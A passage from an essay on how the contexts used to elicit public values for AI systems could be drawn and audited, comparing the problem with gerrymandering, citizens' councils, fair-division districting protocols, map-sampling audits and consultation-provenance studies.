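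*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gave Wikipedia editors more control. Wikipedia uses AI tools to flag damaging edits, and the researchers built a system that let editors choose the cases for testing these tools. For a week, 12 editors picked edits during their normal work. They labelled whether each edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith, and discussed their disagreements.

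The resulting 757 edits were not typical of Wikipedia. The editors labelled 61% of them damaging and 48% bad faith, probably because they normally looked for vandalism. They noticed the imbalance themselves and added a statement that the dataset was not a representative sample. About 43% of the edits had a label from only one person.

The editors also changed which edits counted as damaging. When they disagreed about whether adding too many links damages an article, they took the question to the project-wide discussion page and rewrote the researchers' definition of damage. Under the new definition, an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging. Changing a context's description similarly changes which scenarios it covers.

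On the editors' dataset, Wikipedia's existing tool scored 0.84 and its planned replacement 0.79, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The developers had found the replacement better when they tested both tools on records of which edits people had undone. The two tests used different cases and different labels, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the choice of cases. But letting users build the test can change which system looks better.

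More recently, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation. In workshops two weeks later, the participants worked out which of their values had been at risk, such as research integrity or sustainability. They had mostly experienced the mismatches as surprising answers or as failures in a task or social exchange, and less often as ethical violations. Designers who started from a list of moral issues might have missed many of these moments.

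The researchers had already narrowed the subject to models used as research assistants, and they recruited participants through their own academic networks. They also wanted to explore how people could influence a model during use, not to agree on a set of contexts for everyone. A larger process could begin with such diaries, but it would still need to group the entries and find situations nobody in the sample had encountered.

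### Participants challenge a context

Many assemblies let members ask to divide a question, so that people who support only part of a proposal can vote on each part separately. The rules of the US House of Representatives let a single member demand this if each part could stand on its own. Robert's Rules of Order, a manual that many American associations follow, usually requires a majority vote to divide a question. The public editing planned for Case Repositories comes close to this kind of division, but it starts from individual cases.

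A participant who thinks the context "when the user is in distress" is too broad could propose splitting it into two narrower ones, such as "when the user is grieving" and "when the user is in danger", and give an example of each. Other participants, who don't know which values have the most support so far, would then sort the existing scenarios into the two new contexts. If they often disagreed about where a scenario belongs, the proposal would fail because the boundary is unclear. Otherwise, a new sample of people would judge the values in each context, and the split would be kept if different values won.

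A proposal to merge two contexts could go through the same steps. The merger would stand if the same value wins in each context and in the combined one. The combined context needs its own check because, under PageRank, a value can win two contexts separately and lose when they are combined. The participant who wanted the AI to encourage faith "only with fellow Christians" would at least have had somewhere to record that condition, and others could have argued against it.

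The result can depend on who approves a split. Suppose all six scenarios from the earlier example start in one context, "any decision". Value A governs it with a small majority of the judgements. If the people who made those judgements vote on the boundaries, and each backs whatever helps their own value, A's supporters can block every split.

If any participant can demand a split, a supporter of B can ask for a separate context for marriage. Value B then governs the other five scenarios, even though most people chose A for retraining. But a supporter of A can respond by demanding a separate context for retraining.

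With two values and no limit on demands, these exchanges end only when each scenario gets the value its majority prefers. As long as a scenario has the other value, a supporter of its majority's choice gains by splitting it off from its context. The split doesn't change the result for any other scenario, because removing that scenario only increases the governing value's majority in the rest of the context.

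A right to demand that a context be split therefore protects people better than a majority vote on boundaries, at least for scenarios they have already judged. The context descriptions still determine what happens in new conversations, and each demand may add another context. A panel chosen by lot could decide whether a proposed description is clear and fair, but it should not include anyone who proposed it or who will judge the values afterwards.

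### A separate body sets the questions

Since 2019, a permanent Citizens' Council in the German-speaking region of Belgium has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). For each topic, the council convenes a new assembly of randomly selected residents to make recommendations. The assembly then words its own question and chooses which experts to hear, as *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* describes.

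Assemblies have considered care, inclusive education, housing, digitalisation and the integration of immigrants, among other topics. Parliament does not have to follow their advice, but it adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, some in modified form.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* describes an earlier version of the system, in which politicians had no control over the topics. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in a review of the first five years also titled *The Ostbelgien Model*, report that at least one topic must now come from the Bureau of Parliament, where the political groups set the parliamentary agenda. Members of parliament wanted a way to ask for advice on their upcoming priorities. The change may give citizens more influence over new laws, but Velghe and colleagues recommend monitoring how much control parliament gains over the agenda.

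An AI company could copy the council by setting up a panel drawn by lot from people who took part in an earlier elicitation. The panel would decide which parts of life to cover and write the contexts, and a new sample of the public would judge the values. Panel members would know what it is like to answer a question that is too broad. But the company would have the same reason as the parliament to ask for topics to be put on the agenda, because it knows which decisions it is about to make.

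Districting commissions provide better evidence on whether results change when interested parties no longer draw the lines. McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues (2024), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, studied the congressional maps that states drew after the 2010 and 2020 censuses. They compared each map with computer-generated maps that followed the state's rules but ignored how people voted. They also checked whether maps improved more in states that had changed their procedures than in states that had not.

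They estimate that moving from a legislature controlled by one party to an independent commission reduces that party's unfair advantage by about half a seat per state. This is a large effect, because gerrymandering usually gains a party less than one or two seats in a state. The share of competitive seats would rise from 25% to 38% on average.

Not every commission works this well. New York's failed to agree on a map, so the legislature drew one, which a court then struck down as a gerrymander. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca (2023), in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*, add that Virginia's evenly divided commission also failed to agree, and that Utah's legislators changed the law to let themselves bypass theirs. In Michigan, by contrast, no partisan body can veto the commission's map. McCartan and colleagues estimate that using Michigan's system nationwide would have made election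 results respond more to changes in votes, but that using New York's or Ohio's would not.

A council that writes contexts for an AI could also lose its power if company staff can still rewrite the prompt that matches conversations to contexts. An independent council would need to control that prompt too, or at least have the right to review changes to it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" that help separate these powers. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it chooses the remit, which is the question or task it gives the public, and treats the answer as advice. A level 2 process produces a complete decision, which the company adopts unless it uses a veto or amendment procedure set in advance. At level 3 the decision is binding. At level 4 binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, such as whenever the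 company is about to release a new model. Democratic bodies gain the power to decide when and how to use such processes only at level 5.

A company could therefore reach level 3 or even level 4 while its own staff still drew the contexts. The public's choice would be binding, but the company would have chosen the question. Level 5 could transfer power over the contexts to democratic bodies, if their authority covered the descriptions and the matching step.

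In its *Frequently asked questions*, the AI & Democracy Foundation, which develops the levels, lists other ways to set a remit. A fixed rule can trigger a process, or an outside group such as a civil society organisation can identify a problem and convene a process to address it. These methods would give the company less control over which questions the public considers, although whoever wrote the rule or convened the process would gain some.

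Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level for every decision. If participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding could leave everyone worse off. The same risk applies to contexts, because a badly drawn one can affect many conversations that the participants never considered.

### Rivals divide the task

Commissions depend on finding people whom both sides trust. *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) instead proposes a method, "I cut, you freeze", that uses the parties' rivalry to limit them. One party draws a complete map. The other party freezes one district, which can no longer be changed, then redraws the rest of the state however it likes and passes the new map back. They take turns until every district is frozen.

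We can see how this works in the earlier state with 300 Green voters, 200 Purple voters and five districts of 100. Acting alone, Green could win all five seats and Purple could win three. Suppose Green draws first, both parties play as well as they can, and geography doesn't limit the districts:

| Who draws | The map of what remains | What the other party freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Five districts, each with 60 Greens and 40 Purples | One of these, a Green seat |
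| Purple | One district with 100 Greens; three with narrow Purple majorities | The district with 100 Greens |
| Green | One district with 100 Purples; two with 70 Greens and 30 Purples | The district with 100 Purples |
| Purple | One district with 100 Greens; one with 60 Purples and 40 Greens | The district with 100 Greens |

Purple has no real choice in the first round, because all five districts are alike. After that, each party freezes a district made up entirely of its own voters, which wins the seat with far more votes than needed. The last district goes to Purple, so Green wins three seats and Purple two. If Purple draws first, Green wins three or four seats, depending on who wins a district with an exact tie.

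Pegden and colleagues prove that, with an odd number of districts and leaving ties aside, the party with more than half of the votes always wins more than half of the seats if both parties play optimally. A party's share of the seats need not match its share of the votes. With very many districts, a party with a share α of the vote, where α is at most one half, wins a share 2α² of the seats, so 40% of the vote brings 32% of the seats.

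The method also limits packing. In a state with *n* districts, either party can prevent any group the size of one district from having more than 2/√*n* of its members in a single district. With 25 districts, the limit is 40% of the group.

This protection depends on each party freezing a district that its rival drew. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) points out that the order of freezing and redrawing is crucial. If each party could freeze its own districts, half of the map would favour one party and half the other. The totals might balance, but either party could still pack any group it chose.

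Palmer and colleagues propose a shorter method, Define-Combine. To make *N* districts, one party draws 2*N* small ones and the other joins neighbouring ones in pairs. Palmer explains in BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians’ Gerrymandering?* that this makes packing harder, because the second party can pair each small district full of its own supporters with one where it is in a minority and win the resulting seats.

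They tested Define-Combine in simulations using 429 congressional seats and the 2020 presidential vote. If Democrats drew every map alone, they won 334 seats, and if Republicans did, Democrats won 137. Who drew the maps could therefore decide 197 seats. Under Define-Combine, which party went first in each state affected only 46. The simulations assume that both parties care only about seats and know how everyone will vote. But the simulations use real geography, unlike the seat guarantee for "I cut, you freeze".

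Geography is less of a problem for contexts because scenarios have no agreed map. Rivals could group any scenarios together, as in Pegden and colleagues' simplest model. But a context also needs a description that applies to new conversations. A rival who grouped scenarios about a marriage, a broadband plan and a CV might win that context but leave the AI with no usable rule for the next user.

Define-Combine also needs many more scenarios than contexts. With six scenarios and three contexts, the first side has to define six narrow contexts of one scenario each, so it has no choice to make, while the second side can choose any of 15 pairings. In the earlier example, if A's supporters did the pairing, they would pair marriage with one everyday choice and retraining with another, and A would govern four scenarios. B's supporters would instead pair marriage with retraining, and B would govern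 the other four scenarios.

The larger problem is that the proofs assume two rivals, with one gaining whatever the other loses, but the moral graph had 85 values, so it is unclear who the two rivals would be. With three or more values, supporters of two could cooperate against supporters of a third.

One possibility is to use groups of people instead of values. Anthropic's public process sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Groups like these could each choose representatives to draw the contexts. This would preserve the rivalry, but a third viewpoint might have no representative, and the designers would choose the software that formed the groups.

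Another option is to choose two panels by lot, one to write narrow contexts and the other to combine them, without telling either panel which values are ahead. The proofs would no longer apply, because the panels would not be trying to win. Still, neither panel could draw the contexts alone, and bribing or pressuring one would achieve less than influencing a single team of designers. This seems more practical than a contest between 85 values, though it needs testing.

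### Organised groups, small samples and duplicates

If the public can draw the boundaries, organised groups can too. A group that prefers B could ask for a separate context for marriage without mentioning that this would give B the other five scenarios. Requiring signatures might make this problem worse, because an organised group could collect them much more easily than a participant acting alone. In East Belgium, residents at first needed 100 signatures to propose a topic, but so few managed this that parliament dropped the requirement.

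Choosing the decision-makers by lot is a better defence. A group that makes up 5% of the population would average about one of the 24 seats on a council like East Belgium's and would almost never have a majority. The defence is weaker if the group's members are much more willing to serve than other people. Settling descriptions before anyone counts the judgements also helps, although groups can often guess which boundary will favour them.

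Even honest participants may ask for more contexts than a process has enough votes to cover. If 60% of the public prefer one value to another, about 65 people must judge the pair to reduce the chance that most of them favor the less popular value to 5%. The roughly 1,500 votes in the moral graph study would be enough for only about 23 such comparisons. In PRISM, where people had 21 models to compare, even samples of 100 produced very noisy rankings.

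Designers could let a new context keep the governing value of the broader one until enough people have judged the new context. Participants could then propose narrow contexts without a handful of votes deciding what an AI does. But the original boundary would stay in force by default, so whoever drew it would keep some of their power. A deadline for collecting the missing votes would limit that power.

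When many people write contexts, someone has to merge the duplicates, and this may give the power to draw contexts back to the designers or their language model. Ovadya and colleagues count Anthropic's process as level 1 at most, partly because the company did not set a procedure in advance for removing duplicates and accepting or rejecting the public's principles. They say it could have reached level 2 with such a procedure. Even a published procedure can favour broad contexts, for example by telling a model to merge anything similar.

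Wikibench relied on people for the equivalent step. Any editor could change the main label on an edit, and the system notified the others who had labelled that edit so they could object. This worked for 12 people who shared customs, but it would be slow for thousands of strangers.

In a larger process, the author of a new context could see the most similar existing one, much as participants in the moral graph study saw existing values cards. The author would then say whether any scenario belongs in only one of the two. If the author can give an example that other participants accept, the contexts stay separate. Software would choose which pairs to show but could not merge them. It might miss some duplicates, but anyone could find these by reading the published list. If software merged contexts automatically, people whose contexts disappeared might never find out.

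## Auditing whether results depend on the boundaries

Outsiders can test how much the boundaries between contexts affected the results, no matter who drew them. Researchers already do this for electoral districts. They have a computer draw thousands of lawful maps, apply the same votes to each one, and count the seats each party would have won. If the real map gives a party more seats than almost all the computer-drawn maps do, geography is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

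Nobody can list every lawful map, so researchers need a varied sample. *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) reports more than six quintillion ways to form Minnesota's state Senate districts just by pairing its existing House districts.

### Drawing the comparison maps

The algorithm in *Recombination*, or ReCom, treats a state as a network in which each precinct is a point and a link joins any two precincts that share a border. It starts from a valid map and repeats four steps:

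1. Choose two neighbouring districts, favouring pairs with a long shared border, and merge them.
2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged area, which is a set of links that connects all its precincts without forming a loop.
3. Look for a link whose removal would split the tree into two parts with nearly equal populations. If there is none, draw another tree. If there are several, pick one at random.
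4. Cut that link. The two parts become new districts, and the rest of the map stays as it was.

Tens of thousands of repetitions take a laptop between a few hours and a few days. An older method, Flip, moves one precinct at a time and tends to stay close to its starting map. DeFord and colleagues compared Flip with ReCom on a square grid with ten districts and a party with 40% of the vote. They put the party's voters in the top rows for one test and in the left-hand columns for another. After a million steps, Flip had mostly produced maps that gave the party four seats in the first test and none in the second. After only 10,000 steps, ReCom had produced maps that gave it three to five seats in both.

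Most connected maps have long, winding districts, so a map picked at random from all of them usually would too. ReCom favours compact districts, which have many more spanning trees. DeFord and colleagues consider this an advantage because most states want compact districts. But few states define "compact", and the researchers stress that no districting law is precise enough to have only one mathematical reading. Whoever turns the rules into code has to choose a reading, and those choices affect which maps count as normal.

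### From Wisconsin to *Rucho*

In the Supreme Court case *Gill v. Whitford*, the challengers to Wisconsin's State Assembly map, Act 43, relied on the efficiency gap. This measure counts a vote as wasted if it went to a loser or if the winner didn't need it. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes. If five districts each have 60 Greens and 40 Purples, the Purples waste 200 votes and the Greens waste 50, so the gap is 150 out of 500, or 30%.

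Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2018), in *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map*, started from the real map and moved one ward at a time from a district to its neighbour, about a trillion times. They kept the districts connected, similar in population and reasonable in shape, and calculated each map's efficiency gap from the 2012 presidential vote. The real map had a larger gap than roughly 99.99999% of the others.

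The test is valid even though a trillion maps that each differ from the last by one ward are not a random sample. If the real map were drawn at random from all valid maps, the probability that it would rank among the worst share *ε* of the maps on such a walk would be at most √(2*ε*). With one version of the rule about shape, *ε* was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability was at most about 0.0002. When Chikina and colleagues stopped protecting certain counties and seven districts with non-white majorities, this upper bound rose only to 0.0008. Small changes quickly made the map fairer, which they take as a sign that someone had crafted it carefully.

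The same researchers' test also served as evidence in a 2018 case where Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the state's congressional map, according to *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025).

A test can show that a map is unusual, but a court must still decide how unusual a lawful map may be. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court discussed outlier evidence at length but refused to set a limit, by five votes to four. According to DeFord and colleagues, the majority thought it too hard for a federal court to say "how much is too much". State courts can still hear partisan gerrymandering cases, and some states prohibit the practice.

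### Measures that miss a biased map

The outcome of a test depends on the measure it uses. Ratliff and colleagues searched for Texas congressional maps that would give Democrats as many seats as possible, and found at most 16 of 36. Keeping the efficiency gap within eight percentage points of zero reduced this to 13. Applying the same limit to the mean-median difference, which is a party's median vote share across districts minus its average share, had no effect, because every map in the search already met it, whether Democrats won 7 seats or 16. They advise against fixed limits on any single measure and recommend comparing a map with many alternatives.

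Even that comparison can miss a gerrymander. Clark and colleagues deliberately made biased maps of North Carolina and checked how many a later version of the Wisconsin test would detect. It detected 98% using partisan Gini, which compares the parties' seats at every possible share of the vote, 76% using the efficiency gap, and 62% using the mean-median difference. But it detected only 10% using the number of safe seats, and 0.5% using partisan bias, which compares the parties' seats at a single share of the vote.

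Clark and colleagues suggest that the last two measures did badly because they can take only a few values, so many maps tie and few stand out. The test rarely flagged an unbiased map, so a positive result is strong evidence of bias, but a negative one may be very weak evidence against it. The test could do even worse on real gerrymanders, which are much less biased than these maps.

### Testing contexts in the same way

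An audit of contexts can follow the same plan. The designers record every judgement by scenario, and someone states which ways of dividing the scenarios into contexts are admissible. The auditor then works out which values win under each division and reports how often each value governs each scenario.

The example with six scenarios is small enough to check completely. Value A's support there was 92 out of 100 on marriage, 85 on retraining and 40 on each everyday choice. Across all 203 partitions, A does as follows:

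| Scenarios A governs | Partitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 60 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 60 | 29.6% |
| 5 | 36 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 16 | 7.9% |

The only partition that limits A to one scenario puts marriage in one context and everything else in another, so an auditor would have good reason to ask why the designers chose it. Small changes undo this result too. One scenario can be moved into the other context or into a new one in 11 ways. A governs more scenarios after every one of these moves, and at least five scenarios after nine of them. The result would also reverse if six people changed their minds, because B wins "other decisions" by only 255 to 245.

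An outlier does not prove manipulation, though. Giving each of the six scenarios its own context follows people's judgements as closely as possible, yet A then wins only two scenarios. A wins two or fewer in just 31 of the 203 partitions (15%), so designers who respected the majority on every scenario would look slightly suspicious. A usually wins more because its large majorities on marriage and retraining often outweigh B's majorities on the everyday choices in the same context. The typical partition isn't a neutral standard, because it overrules some local majorities.

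The audit can also miss a partition that deserves attention. Dividing the scenarios into "home" and "work" gives A all six, although most people preferred B in four of them. Since 7.9% of partitions also give A all six, a test that flags only the most extreme 5% would miss this one. The number of scenarios a value governs has the same weakness as the number of safe seats, because only a few totals are possible.

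Reporting the results for each scenario is more informative, and it doesn't require deciding how much dependence on the boundaries is too much. A governs the marriage question in all 203 partitions and the retraining question in 202, so the boundaries hardly matter there. A governs each everyday choice in 88 partitions (43%), and B governs it in the other 115. The designers' choice of boundaries therefore decides what the AI does about a broadband plan, but almost never what it does about a career.

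With more scenarios, auditors would need to sample partitions, because 10 scenarios have 115,975 and 20 have about 52 trillion. They could adapt ReCom by merging two contexts and splitting them again at random. To avoid meaningless contexts, they could link similar scenarios and require every context to form a connected group, but somebody would have to judge which scenarios are similar.

### Who decides which partitions count

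So far every partition has counted equally, including many that nobody would propose, such as one that puts a marriage and a broadband plan in one context and a car seat and a CV in another. An auditor could reasonably limit the comparison, but the limit affects the findings:

| Admissible partitions | Number | Those where A governs a given everyday choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 88 (43%) |
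| At least two scenarios in every context | 41 | 25 (61%) |
| Exactly two contexts | 31 | 22 (71%) |
| No context mixes scenarios with different majorities | 30 | 0 |

Each rule is sensible. A context with only one scenario gives an AI little guidance elsewhere, two contexts are easy to explain to the public, and mixing different majorities in one context overrules some of them. But an auditor who required at least two scenarios in every context would report that A usually governs the broadband plan, one who allowed all the partitions would report that B usually does, and one who applied the strictest rule would see no sign that the boundaries matter.

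Whoever defines "admissible" takes over some of the designers' power. If the designers write the definition, they can choose one that makes their own contexts look ordinary. An independent auditor or a panel chosen by lot would have less reason to do this, but their definition would still affect the result.

Moving the power from drawing single boundaries to choosing a general rule is still worthwhile, because a rule is harder to tailor to one result, especially if it is public before anyone votes. People can also argue about whether contexts should have a minimum size without knowing which value this would help. When they can't agree, the auditor can publish the results under several rules, as in the table.

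### Checks before and after the vote

Designers can publish their contexts before they collect any judgements, along with the scenarios in each, the rule for choosing winners and any prompts for language models. They then can't quietly adjust a boundary after seeing who won. Designers who have already run a pilot could still draw boundaries to suit its results, and advance publication gives organised groups time to work out which boundaries matter. If such groups are a serious risk, the designers could deposit the contexts with an independent body and publish them after the vote. The prompt that matches new conversations to contexts needs the same protection.

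Auditors also need data for each scenario. From a pooled count of 337 out of 600, they cannot tell that 92 of those judgements concerned a marriage. If each judgement has an anonymous code for the person who made it, auditors can check whether the same people are in the minority in every scenario. Designers can release the judgements without the interviews, which matters when participants have discussed their own abortions or pregnancy scares.

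A *multiverse analysis* repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Suppose designers could choose among three language models to write the contexts, two prompts, two vote minimums and two methods of choosing winners, giving 24 versions of the study. If value A governs a scenario in 23 of them, the designers' choices hardly matter for that scenario, but if it governs in 12, they matter a great deal. Unlike a list of every partition, a multiverse contains only contexts that a person or model would really write, but it can't include alternatives that nobody thought of.

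An auditor could start by having a second language model match a set of new conversations to the existing contexts, then counting how often the governing value changes. This test is simple and needs no new votes. A more demanding test would have the second model write new context strings for the original scenarios. People would then need to vote again, since a vote about "when the user is in distress" doesn't establish how someone would vote about "when the user faces a crisis". Agreement between the two models would be only modest evidence that the boundaries are sound, because models that learned from similar text may group situations in similar ways.

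### Tracing whose views were lost

Regrouping judgements can't recover a view that disappeared before anyone recorded it. In the moral graph study, for example, the condition "only with fellow Christians" never reached the values card. Participatory provenance is a method for checking for such losses by comparing what people wrote with what appears in the result. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) applies it to Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy.

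More than 11,000 Canadians took part in the consultation. The government used language models and human reviewers to sort their responses, and used the output in drafting its report. Mahajan studied 5,253 responses on two topics, AI education and public trust in AI, from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom had answered on both. The official summary of each topic had six sentences. Software converted each response and summary sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and a response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest summary sentence.

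Mahajan classed a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. This applied to 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals are not very informative, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of scores fall that far below the average. The differences between groups matter more. Mahajan used software to sort the responses into groups with similar content, and found very uneven rates of exclusion:

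| Group of responses | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries left out dissent. The highest exclusion rates support this, but the pattern is less consistent than Mahajan suggests. The education summary covered the sceptics very well, and half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation were excluded although their view was hardly radical. Short responses also had lower scores, so some people may have been left out because of how they wrote.

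Mahajan compared each six-sentence official summary with sets of six randomly chosen responses. The official summary's average coverage was about 9% lower than that of the random sets on education and 8% lower on trust. Part of the gap may come from style, since people's comments probably resemble each other more than they resemble a polished summary. A fair generalisation can also score low, such as one that turns a fear that AI will destroy teaching into "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a view was lost.

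Sorting responses into groups for the audit also draws boundaries, and a group's exclusion rate depends on which responses it contains. For trust, the method for choosing the number of groups first gave 15, but those groups changed too much when Mahajan left out some of the responses, so the study used seven. Mahajan then tried two more and two fewer groups for each topic, and the most and least excluded groups stayed broadly the same. In 86% to 91% of cases, two other models for converting text into numbers gave the same result as the original on whether a response was excluded. This is close to a multiverse analysis, and the designers of a value elicitation could likewise vary their contexts to see whether the results change.

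### What auditors could do with existing data

The Meaning Alignment Institute released an online explorer for its moral graph, along with data about the participants and their contributions. An auditor can merge two contexts by giving their links the same label, then rerun PageRank to see whether the winning value changes. Klingefjord and colleagues also published the prompts for their interviews and stories, so others can repeat those steps with a newer model.

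Splitting a context is much harder because it requires new votes. A vote that one value is wiser "when the user is in distress" does not show whether the participant was thinking of grief or danger. The graph's three scenarios can also be grouped in only five ways. An audit of this graph could show that some winners depend on how contexts are merged, but not that the winners would stay the same across a wider range of situations.

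OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers, allows more auditing. According to OpenAI's *Public input on model behavior*, it has two files organised by conversation and one by participant, and includes people's assessments and their reasons. An auditor can therefore check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

The auditor could first sort the prompts by the twelve Model Spec principles behind them. There are 4,213,597 ways to group twelve principles into contexts, few enough for a computer to check them all. If every context has equal weight, the auditor could count how many of these groupings make one model score higher than another.

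Finding the governing values would take more work, because each prompt has its own criteria. In three examples from Hitzig and colleagues, the main criteria include giving both sides on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, a neutral tone on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and challenging sexist stereotypes for a manager who wants to avoid hiring women. If the auditor groups the first two prompts as questions about economics, neutrality seems to govern the context. If the auditor groups the second and third as questions about the treatment of women, challenging stereotypes is a strong alternative to neutrality. Before counting anything, the auditor would have to decide whether "giving both sides" and "a neutral tone" are the same value.
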